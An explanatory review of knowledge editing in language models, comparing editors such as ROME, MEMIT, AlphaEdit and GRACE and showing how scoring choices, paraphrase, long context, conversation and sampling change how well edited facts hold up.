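# How well edited facts in language models hold up under rewording, long context and conflicting prompts

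## What is an edited fact, and how is an edit usually judged?

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is the practice of changing one fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of what it has learned unchanged. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it learns facts from the text it is trained on. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to correct them directly. Published success rates are often close to 100%, but most are measured with the same short prompt used to make the edit. They therefore reveal little about what happens when the wording changes or the question comes up halfway through a conversation.

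*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses Tim Cook to illustrate an edited fact. An unedited model completes the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple", and the edit is meant to change that to "Amazon". Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which here is Tim Cook, works for, Apple. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, so Apple is the old answer and Amazon the new one. A reversion is a return to the old answer after the edit. The new answer is deliberately false, because the editor would look better than it is if the model already leaned towards that answer. A statement and its reverse need separate edits, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) points out, so this edit does nothing for a prompt that starts with Amazon and asks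 who works there.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models that appear in much of this research, have 48 and 28 layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. An attention block adds information from that token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds something that depends on that position alone. For the vector $h$ at layer $l$:

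$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the attention block's contribution and $m$ the MLP's. This running sum is the residual stream. From its final value at the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Since layers only add, a push towards Amazon in layer 6 can still lose to later layers that push towards Apple.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced where the answer comes from by disabling parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts per model that the model recalled correctly. In the early layers, MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token ("Cook"), most of them irrelevant to the question. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, attention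 heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, extract the attribute that fits and carry it to the last token of the prompt. Blocking the path from the subject to that token in those layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. This account covers most cases but not all of them. In GPT-2 XL, an attention block promoted the final answer to first place in 68% of the queries.

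Meng and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion with what they call causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's tokens until the model lost the fact, then restored single vectors to see which ones brought it back. Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most, so they chose to edit there. But finding that a fact passes through a layer is weaker evidence than it seems that an edit should be made there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13), across 652 facts in GPT-J, between the strength of the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit at that layer.

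The logit lens is a simpler tool for looking inside a model. It takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the final vector into word probabilities. This shows which words would be most probable if the network stopped at that layer. For the subject "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, they include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When a model with the Tim Cook edit is asked about the iPhone, "Apple" becomes more probable in the later layers. The results are approximate, and Geva and colleagues warn that they are least reliable in early layers.

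### The main editors

Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer and a token position and rewrite the association stored there. ROME (Meng and colleagues) changes one matrix in one MLP. The vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token is called the key, and the vector that comes out is called the value. ROME alters the matrix so that the key for Tim Cook returns a value that leads the model to answer Amazon. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to the same calculation to remove the part of the weight change that would disturb a large sample of other facts.

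MEND uses a hypernetwork, a second network trained in advance to convert the training signal from a new fact into a change to the model's weights. SERAC (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*) leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits in a list. A classifier checks whether a question falls under one of the edits; if it does, a small separate model answers, and otherwise the original model does. GRACE also preserves the original weights and adds a memory module for the edits. In-context editing methods, such as IKE, supply the new fact in the prompt. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) would class GRACE and IKE as retrieval and reserve the word "editing" for changes to the model itself. It still makes sense to include them in a comparison of robustness, since they serve the same purpose.

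### Two datasets and three scores

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false edits. One changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its edit prompt comes with two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other organisations headquartered in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber. Unrelated text usually precedes the paraphrases, on the assumption that it should make no difference.

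The older dataset zsRE consists of questions with true answers. A sample record has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a clumsy rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off.

Both datasets yield the same three scores:

- Efficacy is the rate of success on the edit prompt itself.
- Generalization is the rate of success on paraphrases of it.
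- Specificity is the share of other facts that the edit leaves unchanged.

For the Tim Cook edit, "Tim Cook's employer is" would test generalization and "Steve Jobs worked for" would test specificity. The specificity score depends a good deal on which other facts are tested. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL one fact at a time using plain fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on the new fact. Specificity barely changed on zsRE, which uses randomly chosen unrelated questions, going from 24.2% before the edit to 23.2% after. It fell from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact, where the other subjects share the edited subject's old answer. The damage was to facts close to the edited one, which zsRE does not test.

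### Three ways of counting a success

All three scores depend on what counts as a success on a single prompt, and the definition varies. CounterFact studies usually require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Under a stricter rule, exact match, the new answer must be the model's top choice. A third approach is to have the model generate text and check that it contains the new answer and not the old one. The invented numbers below show four ways an edited model might continue "Tim Cook works for".

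| Probability of "Amazon" | Probability of "Apple" | Text the model generates | New answer beats old | Exact match | New in text, old absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Amazon, where he runs the retail business | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | a large technology company in California | yes | no | no |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | Amazon. He has led Apple since 2011 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | the online retailer Amazon | yes | no | yes |

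Suppose that 100 test prompts are split 40, 25, 20 and 15 across these rows. The same edited model then scores 100% by comparison, 60% by exact match and 55% by generated text. The last two scores are close, but the two methods give different results on 35 of the prompts. Checking the generated text also has faults, since it would fail "Amazon, after many years at Apple" even though that answer fits the edit.

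Comparison scores can also mislead because a model with no usable preference between the two answers gets about 50%, which looks like half a success. After 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues in the MEMIT paper measured efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact at 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%, about what random choice would produce. On zsRE, where the answer had to be the model's top choice, efficacy after the same number of ROME edits was 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%.

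An edited model can also get a high comparison score and still generate poor text. In the same experiments, fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy on CounterFact, but the edited model could no longer write properly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's probability scores after 2,000 edits almost exactly, but the edited models produced incoherent text. The released code for generating text caused part of the problem, and they could not establish whether the editing caused the rest.

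Specificity is the hardest of the three to measure. Under the comparison rule, the prompt "Steve Jobs worked for" passes as long as the model rates Apple as more likely than Amazon, even if it now answers "Microsoft". Exact match is too strict, because it rejects correct answers that are phrased differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave 2,000 of the zsRE specificity questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only about a third of its replies agreed in meaning with the dataset's answer, and within that third the exact-match score was 0.5%. Many studies therefore give credit token by token while feeding the model the correct earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. That score was 40.6% where the model knew the answer and 37.6% where it did not, so it barely reflects whether the model knows the answer.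 They propose comparing the model's output before and after the edit instead of using reference answers, which seems right, since specificity is supposed to mean "unchanged".

### One edit and a thousand

In a single-edit test, the researcher restores the original model after every edit, so the model contains only one edited fact at a time. In a mass-editing test, the model contains many edited facts, stored in the same matrices. The researcher may add them as one batch, using a calculation that balances them against each other, or sequentially, so that each new edit changes weights that earlier edits have already altered. Mass tests therefore measure interference between edits as well as the quality of each edit, and results from one setting are a poor guide to results in the other.

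ROME's efficacy on GPT-J was 99.9% for single edits, but when edits were applied sequentially, it did well up to 10 and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT, given 10,000 facts in one batch, kept 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalization on the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT also degraded when it edited GPT-J one fact at a time, with some edits failing and neighbouring facts steadily eroding. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 (8B) and reported 65.7% efficacy for MEMIT, compared with 98.9% for AlphaEdit.

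AlphaEdit can also fail after many edits. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed its efficacy at 2,000 edits, but by 5,000 it had fallen to between 48% and 50% in all four models they tested, which is again about chance level. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. They could not explain the recovery, so 5,000 edits is better treated as a warning than as a firm threshold.

These are all comparison scores. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let the edited models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. Single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across six editors. When they applied edits one after another, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

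### Which prompts an edit should reach

None of the three scores covers everything a user would expect of a changed fact. Mitchell and colleagues define a more useful concept, the scope of an edit, as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. A robust edit gives the right answer for every input in its scope and changes no answers outside it.

The scope of the Tim Cook edit includes rewordings of the question, as well as the same question asked after three paragraphs about iPhones or late in a long chat. It also includes prompts whose correct answer is not "Amazon". "True or false: Tim Cook works for Apple" should now get "false", and a question about the city where Cook's employer has its headquarters should get "Seattle". Steve Jobs's employer and Cook's place of birth are outside the scope. A prompt such as "Tim Cook does not work for" is a useful check, because it shares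 nearly every word with the edit prompt but "Amazon" would be wrong. An editor that merely ties the name Cook to the word Amazon will fail this check even though it passes the usual efficacy test.

Some prompts have no agreed answer after an edit. The edit changes where Cook works but does not specify who now runs Apple, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. The hardest case is a prompt that states that Cook works for Apple. If the model then answers "Apple", it may be following the prompt, as it might with any unedited fact, or the edit may have failed, and the answer alone is not enough to determine which.

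## Does an edit survive rewording and unaided generation?

Rewording the question is about the mildest test of an edit's scope, and editing methods do well on it by the usual scores. MEMIT, for example, scored 88.6% on generalization after 10,000 edits. In single-edit tests of Llama-2-7b-chat on zsRE, Yang and colleagues obtained 94.9% for MEND under the conventional scoring and 95.0% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the words of the new answer.

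The paraphrases behind such scores stay close to the edit prompt. One CounterFact edit, reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), changes the answer to "Selma Kurz was employed in" from Vienna to London and is tested with "Selma Kurz took up work in". Meng and colleagues drew both paraphrases of each fact from hand-written templates for the relation and filled in the subject's name. The paraphrases in zsRE come from back-translation (translating a question into another language and back), according to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026). In CounterFact the name never changes, and ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer to its last token. A high score therefore shows little more than that an edit tolerates a synonym. Rewording can go much further, for instance to fill-in-the-blank questions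 or a pronoun in place of the name.

The scoring is lenient too. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) still counts a paraphrase as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one.

### QAEdit and realistic evaluation

Yang and colleagues tested how these scores change when a model answers as it would for a user. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions whose new answers are true, from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). They edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. One edit teaches the model that Grete Stern's husband was Horacio Coppola, and its paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" This rewording is no harsher than those in the older datasets, but the way of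 testing is different.

The conventional test gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output at the length of the reference answer and measures the share of tokens that match. The realistic test adds the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question and lets the model write its own answer until a natural stop, such as a full stop or a new line. GPT-4o-mini then judges the whole answer right or wrong. The table shows average success in percent for single edits, over six editors and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (one editor did not work with one of the models).

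| Dataset | Edit prompt, conventional | Edit prompt, realistic | Paraphrase, conventional | Paraphrase, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

When the model writes its own answer, rewording lowers the score by only about four points on zsRE and QAEdit but halves it on CounterFact. On zsRE and QAEdit, most of the loss already occurs with the original wording.

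Results also varied widely between editing methods. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, realistic efficacy was 69.1% for ROME, 64.9% for MEMIT and 56.0% for FT-M, but only 12.1% for WISE and 1.8% for GRACE, both of which keep edits in a separate memory. All five had scored between 91.0% and 100% on the conventional test.

### How teacher forcing hides an error

The answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. In the example below, which uses invented predictions, each name is one token and the edit has failed, so the model's first choice is "Albert".

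| Step | Answer so far, teacher forcing | Model's next token | Correct? | Answer so far, free generation | Model's next token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Albert | no | (nothing) | Albert | no |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | yes | Albert | Einstein | no |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | yes | Albert Einstein | received | no |

Teacher forcing gives this model a score of 67%, although a user would read that Albert Einstein received the prize. Once the test has supplied "Wilhelm", the model only has to complete the name, which it may well have been able to do before the edit. Liu and colleagues explain that the evaluator appends the reference answer to the question and reads off all the predictions in a single pass, so the model's own wrong token never becomes part of the text. One-token answers are unaffected because there is no earlier answer token to supply.

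The procedure also fixes the length. The output ends after the third token, and nothing the model might have added can count against it.

### Where the lost points go

Yang and colleagues measured these effects separately on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 QAEdit questions and one edit at a time. The table arranges their results in steps from the conventional test to the realistic one. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, and the figures are efficacy in percent.

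| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Natural stop instead of a fixed length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

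For the first four editors, removing teacher forcing accounts for 18% to 31% of the total fall, and letting the answer run to its natural end accounts for 40% to 53%. Fixing the answer's length therefore inflates scores more than teacher forcing does, although teacher forcing has received more attention. GRACE differs because a short instruction before the question breaks most of its edits.

How much of the drop each step accounts for depends on the order of the steps. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing left FT-M's score unchanged and lowered ROME's by 1.8 points, while letting generation run to its natural stop lowered FT-M from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instruction evidently helps a model finish its answer, so the last step lowers the score less when the instruction is present.

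It is debatable how much of that last step is a failure of the edit. One model answered the Nobel question correctly but then repeated Röntgen's full name over and over, which the judge's instructions treat as wrong. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", a confused answer that a user could not rely on. The realistic score does not separate these two kinds of error, so 38.9% on QAEdit is a fair estimate of how often the edited model gives a usable answer, but probably an underestimate of how often the new fact is in place.

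Later work has adopted these lessons unevenly. *HoReN* (2026) drops teacher forcing but still fixes the output at the length of the reference answer, which is the condition that raises scores more. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses free generation throughout, and its automatic marking agreed with human judgement on 96% of 250 answers.

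The scoring method can change which editor looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) tested editors in batches of 16 edits. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last when scored by exact match or on generated text.

### One fact, five kinds of question

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the form of the questions as well as their wording. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, starts from 143,557 facts in the public database Wikidata, excluding those with more than one right answer. They turned the facts into questions, put them to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, and kept the ones each model got wrong. The benchmark contains about 2,000 errors per model, and each edit replaces an error with the true answer.

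Llama3-8B, for example, gave the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago as "Pierreport Hill". The right answer is El Cerro del Aripo. After the edit, the model faces five further questions:

- What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago?
- Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? (yes)
- Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? (no)
- Which of four listed mountains is the highest point?
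- Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?

The two yes/no questions are best read together, because a model that always answers yes would pass the first and fail the second. The reversed question is the least fair of the five, because the reverse of a fact needs its own edit.

Even on the original question, edits succeeded less often than older datasets suggest. FT-M had scored close to 100% for Llama2-7B on three of those datasets, including zsRE, but it corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral. MEMIT's score fell similarly. Part of the reason is that the unedited Llama2-7B already scored between 37% and 61% on the older datasets. Huang and colleagues infer that it already knew many of the answers, though scoring answers token by token may also have contributed. Across the three models, efficacy was generally lowest for FT-L (a more constrained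 fine-tuning), followed by FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA (which trains small added matrices) and ICE (which states the new fact in the prompt), and highest for GRACE.

This ranking did not hold for the five other questions. The unedited models already answered some of them correctly, no doubt partly by guessing, since a random guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time with four options. Compared with that baseline, every editor except ICE either improved the score only slightly or lowered it. FT-L and LoRA lowered it on some question types, and GRACE, the best editor on the original question, lowered it on all of them.

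The result for GRACE fits the earlier table, where it did almost perfectly on the exact edit prompt and failed when an instruction preceded it. But here the answers also became worse than the original model's, which would not happen if GRACE's memory had simply not been triggered. GRACE also disrupted answers to other questions about the same subject, more than any other editor did on Llama2-7B. The memory seems to be triggered sometimes by questions that only resemble the edited one, and then to supply an answer that does not fit.

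### Answers that go back to the old fact

In free generation, an edited model can also revert to the old fact partway through an answer. Park and colleagues give five examples. Asked what people in Colombia understand, one model wrote "English" and then said that the official language is Spanish. Another placed Melilla in Europe and then called it the northernmost city in Africa. Each answer starts with the new fact, so a test that checks only the first few words would pass it.

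This is why Park and colleagues require up to 50 tokens of output to include the new answer and not the old one. Under this rule, some harmless mentions of the old answer also count as failures. In another of their examples, the edit changes Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch, and the model adds that he has a good understanding of French.

Long outputs can overstate an edit's success if the test only requires the new answer to appear somewhere, because a model that writes enough varied text may mention it by accident. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* found that on zsRE a correct answer appeared within the first few tokens or not at all, so long outputs are of little use there.

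After MEMIT made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model met the strict rule on 90.9% of CounterFact edit prompts and 73.2% of paraphrases. On zsRE, where the prompts are questions, it met the rule on 48.7% of edit prompts and 44.6% of paraphrases.

More recent papers still report reversions of this kind. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) includes an answer that gives the edited fact, retracts it and continues from the original knowledge. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a model that names the United States as Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, then immediately "corrects" it to Portugal. They had deliberately weakened that model's training by rewarding the right answer without rewarding consistency, so it is not typical of edited models. These examples do not show how common such reversions are.

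### Sampling and repeated draws

There is little evidence on what happens when an edited model answers the same question several times. Yang and colleagues and *HoReN* use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which amounts to the same thing. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random instead. The temperature $T$ controls how far the draw favours the most probable tokens:

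$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that after an edit "Amazon" has a probability of 0.55 and "Apple" 0.10. Greedy decoding gives "Amazon" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one answer in ten would begin with "Apple", and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten draws is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds in favour of "Amazon" over "Apple" rise from 5.5 to 1 to about 30 to 1. An edit can therefore score perfectly under greedy decoding and still regularly revert to "Apple" in use. Li and colleagues draw eight answers per question at a temperature of 1, but they use them for training and do not report how much the answers vary.

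### Scores after many edits

In the most demanding recent test, from the same work, Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, let the models generate freely and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Their own editor, EtCon, follows each round of editing with reinforcement learning on answers the model generates. The table shows efficacy and generalization in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

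| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 12.7 / 12.5 |
| FT-M | 16.6 / 15.5 | 27.9 / 18.6 | 34.1 / 33.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 / 14.0 | 61.0 / 43.8 | 18.2 / 14.9 |
| WISE | 4.3 / 3.1 | 1.3 / 0.8 | 8.1 / 13.3 |
| GRACE | 5.5 / 3.9 | 2.1 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 13.4 |
| EtCon | 73.5 / 63.1 | 67.1 / 53.4 | 70.7 / 62.7 |

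The prompt also told the models to reason step by step. Yang and colleagues' prompt did not, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. That instruction probably favours EtCon, which is trained on the edited questions with written-out reasoning. Even so, the older editors do badly. AlphaEdit's best result here is 61.0%, whereas it reached 98.9% on a comparison score after twice as many edits to a Llama 3 model of the same size. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored zero on both CounterFact and QAEdit.

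MEMIT scored 0.3% on CounterFact, but Park and colleagues measured 90.9% on the same model with the same number of edits. The most likely explanation is that the edits were batched differently. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT does best when all the edits are applied in a single batch and deteriorates sharply as the batches get smaller. In a smaller experiment, they applied edits for 100 QAEdit questions in five batches of 20, and success on the first batch dropped steeply as later batches were applied. EtCon holds up better under sequential editing, but it also declines. After 3,000 edits on zsRE, its efficacy was 58.2% and its generalization was 48.7%.

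## Does an edit survive long passages and conversations?

Users often ask about a fact after pasting in an article or chatting for several turns. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, ran an early systematic test of edits under such conditions. They edited one fact at a time in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using 2,000 edits each from CounterFact and zsRE. They then asked about the edited fact after four kinds of text:

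- a Wikipedia passage of about 300 words on the subject, with the old answer removed
- the same passage with Wikipedia text on an unrelated subject in front of it
- an invented dialogue about the subject, three to five turns long
- the same dialogue with part of an unrelated conversation, such as a hotel booking, inserted into it

One of their edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". A second version embeds the fact in a longer fill-in-the-blank sentence, and a third replaces the subject with a pronoun ("The language of it is"). The models wrote free-form responses, which counted as correct if the first sentence contained the new answer. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on CounterFact for the 7B model.

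| Text before the question | Question | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| None | Fill in the blank | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Passage | Direct | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Passage | Fill in the blank | 24.7 | 43.9 | 0.4 | 98.3 |
| Passage | Pronoun | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Passage with noise | Direct | 51.7 | 79.9 | 42.2 | 98.3 |
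| Dialogue | Direct | 56.7 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 93.6 |
| Dialogue | Pronoun | 27.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue with noise | Direct | 58.1 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 93.4 |

A related passage nearly halves ROME's score, and a pronoun after the passage brings it down to about a fifth. MEMIT follows the same pattern with smaller losses. A pronoun needs earlier text to refer to, so the pronoun scores reflect the effects of both the text and the pronoun. Adding extra Wikipedia text as noise makes little difference to either editor, with ROME losing four more points and MEMIT about one.

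SERAC fails instead because its classifier does not recognise a fill-in-the-blank sentence as a question about the edit. IKE, which keeps the new fact in the prompt, scored at least 74.7% on CounterFact with every combination of text and question. FT-M, tested on 1,000 edits, also did well, scoring 90.6% after the passage and 85.7% with a pronoun. However, none of these questions would show whether an edit makes the model give the new answer too readily.

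The losses were larger on zsRE, where the passage cut ROME's score from 95.9% to 20.9% and MEMIT's from 92.5% to 40.3%. The larger Llama model was no more robust. Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with facts that had really changed between 2021 and 2023, and the results were better. After a passage, ROME scored 84.4% and MEMIT 80.2%, although fill-in-the-blank questions reduced these scores to 37.0% and 25.3%.

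Many of the wrong answers were reversions to the old answer. With ROME on CounterFact, the old answer appeared in 26.3% of replies to the direct prompt after a passage, and in 34.9% when the question used a pronoun. Ma and colleagues conclude that an edit suppresses the old answer without erasing it. That is plausible, but some reversions may be reasonable inferences from the passage, which can still contain clues to the old answer after the answer itself is removed. The Dehkhoda passage, for example, still mentions Tehran University Press, from which a model could infer "Persian" without any stored knowledge of the dictionary.

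### How much the length of the text matters

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, varied the length of the text before the prompt. They used MEMIT to make 200 CounterFact edits together and counted only answers that matched the new one. On Llama-2-7B, efficacy was 98.5% with nothing before the prompt, 84.2% after five tokens and 77.4% after 50. In a further test with longer prefixes, it fell from 84.8% at five tokens to 66.5% at 200. The first five tokens lowered efficacy by about 14 points, and the next 195 lowered it by about 18. The drop per token is largest at the very start, which is hard to explain by length alone.

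How well an edit survives also depends on the model. MEMIT still scored 82.3% on DeepSeek-7B with 200 preceding tokens, and its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell by only about four points when the number of preceding tokens rose from five to 200.

Extra text can make a model more or less likely to use a fact supplied in the prompt, depending on the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) studies unedited models given prompts that contradict what they have memorised, as prompts do in in-context editing. It reports that adding 128 tokens of unrelated prose made Pythia 2.8B 63.8 percentage points more likely to give the prompt's answer, but made Qwen3-4B 28.2 points less likely and a 3B Ministral model 38.8 points less likely. A result for in-context editing on one model family may therefore not carry over to another.

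### Fifty chats with an edited model

The dialogues in the grid were written in advance, so the edited model had no part in them. For a live test, Ma and colleagues used 50 false facts that MEMIT had successfully edited, one at a time, into Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 played a user and approached each fact through related topics for up to five rounds. Human annotators then read the transcripts.

In 38% of the chats, the model reverted to the old answer. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. Once the conversation had established that Dawkins is a biologist, the model contradicted itself and returned to the original author. The annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the chats, including a claim that nuclear power plants had influenced southern hip hop. In 16%, the model described a real person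 or thing as fictional.

These figures are rough. With only 50 chats, a 38% reversion rate is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 52%. GPT-4 was told to look for confusion and to end by asking about the fact again, and its instructions included an example question that names both the old and the new answer. Some models may therefore have seen the old answer in the conversation before they gave it. For comparison, the experiment offers only one example chat with the unedited model, which kept to the true answer. Llama-2-7B-chat also hallucinates without any editing, so it is unclear how many of the hallucinations the edits caused.

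Later conversation tests have run for up to ten turns, but in all of them the other party disputes the edited fact. Huang and colleagues challenged each edited answer up to ten times. On Llama2-7B, every editing method's score dropped sharply as the challenges continued, while the scores for ROME and MEMIT changed little on Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) edited the opinions that models attribute to public figures, such as Donald Trump's position on abortion. In three-turn conversations on 200 of these edits, the models' answers became less consistent with the edit at each turn.

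*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models in a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Models finetuned on many generated documents that treat the claim as true (synthetic document finetuning) continued to assert the implanted fact, while models given it only in a prompt often abandoned it. These three tests measure resistance to persuasion as much as the effect of a longer conversation.

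### Popular facts are harder to edit robustly

The facts in editing datasets are more obscure than the ones people usually ask about. Ma and colleagues measured popularity in three ways: how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, how many links the subject has in Wikidata, and how many two-step Wikidata paths connect the subject to the answer. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while 10,000 to 100,000 is more common in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two ordinary question-answering datasets.

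They then grouped the CounterFact edits by popularity. Success on the direct prompt stayed high in every group, but success on paraphrases fell as popularity rose. For ROME, paraphrase success was about 14 points below average for the most viewed subjects, 21 points below for the most connected and 9 points below for those most closely tied to the answer. For MEMIT, the gaps were 11, 13 and 7 points.

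A likely reason is that an edit has less to override when the model has only weakly learned the old fact. Even with worked examples in the prompt, the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat could complete only 57% of the CounterFact facts. In about one in six CounterFact records and more than a third of zsRE records, it did not assign the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Scores on these datasets therefore probably overstate how well edits to well-known facts hold up. The popularity analysis used the datasets' own short paraphrases, so it does not show whether the gap widens after a long passage.

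### What happens when the model writes at length

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write paragraph-length articles. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model writes one article about the tower and a separate one about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Both prompts list points to include, such as the city and country.

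A smaller language model, trained on ratings by GPT-4 and by people, scored the articles from 1 to 7. The table shows average scores for Llama-2-7b-chat over 300 single edits from CounterFact and zsRE.

| Editor | Article reflects the edit | Article keeps other facts | The two articles agree | Natural writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
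| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT did best at working the new fact into the article, but they also changed many facts that the edit had not mentioned, which Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. Some drift is correct, since an edit that moves a tower to Rome also moves it to Italy. But articles written by people for the same kind of edit reflected the new fact better than ROME's did and kept more of the other facts, so much of ROME's drift was unnecessary.

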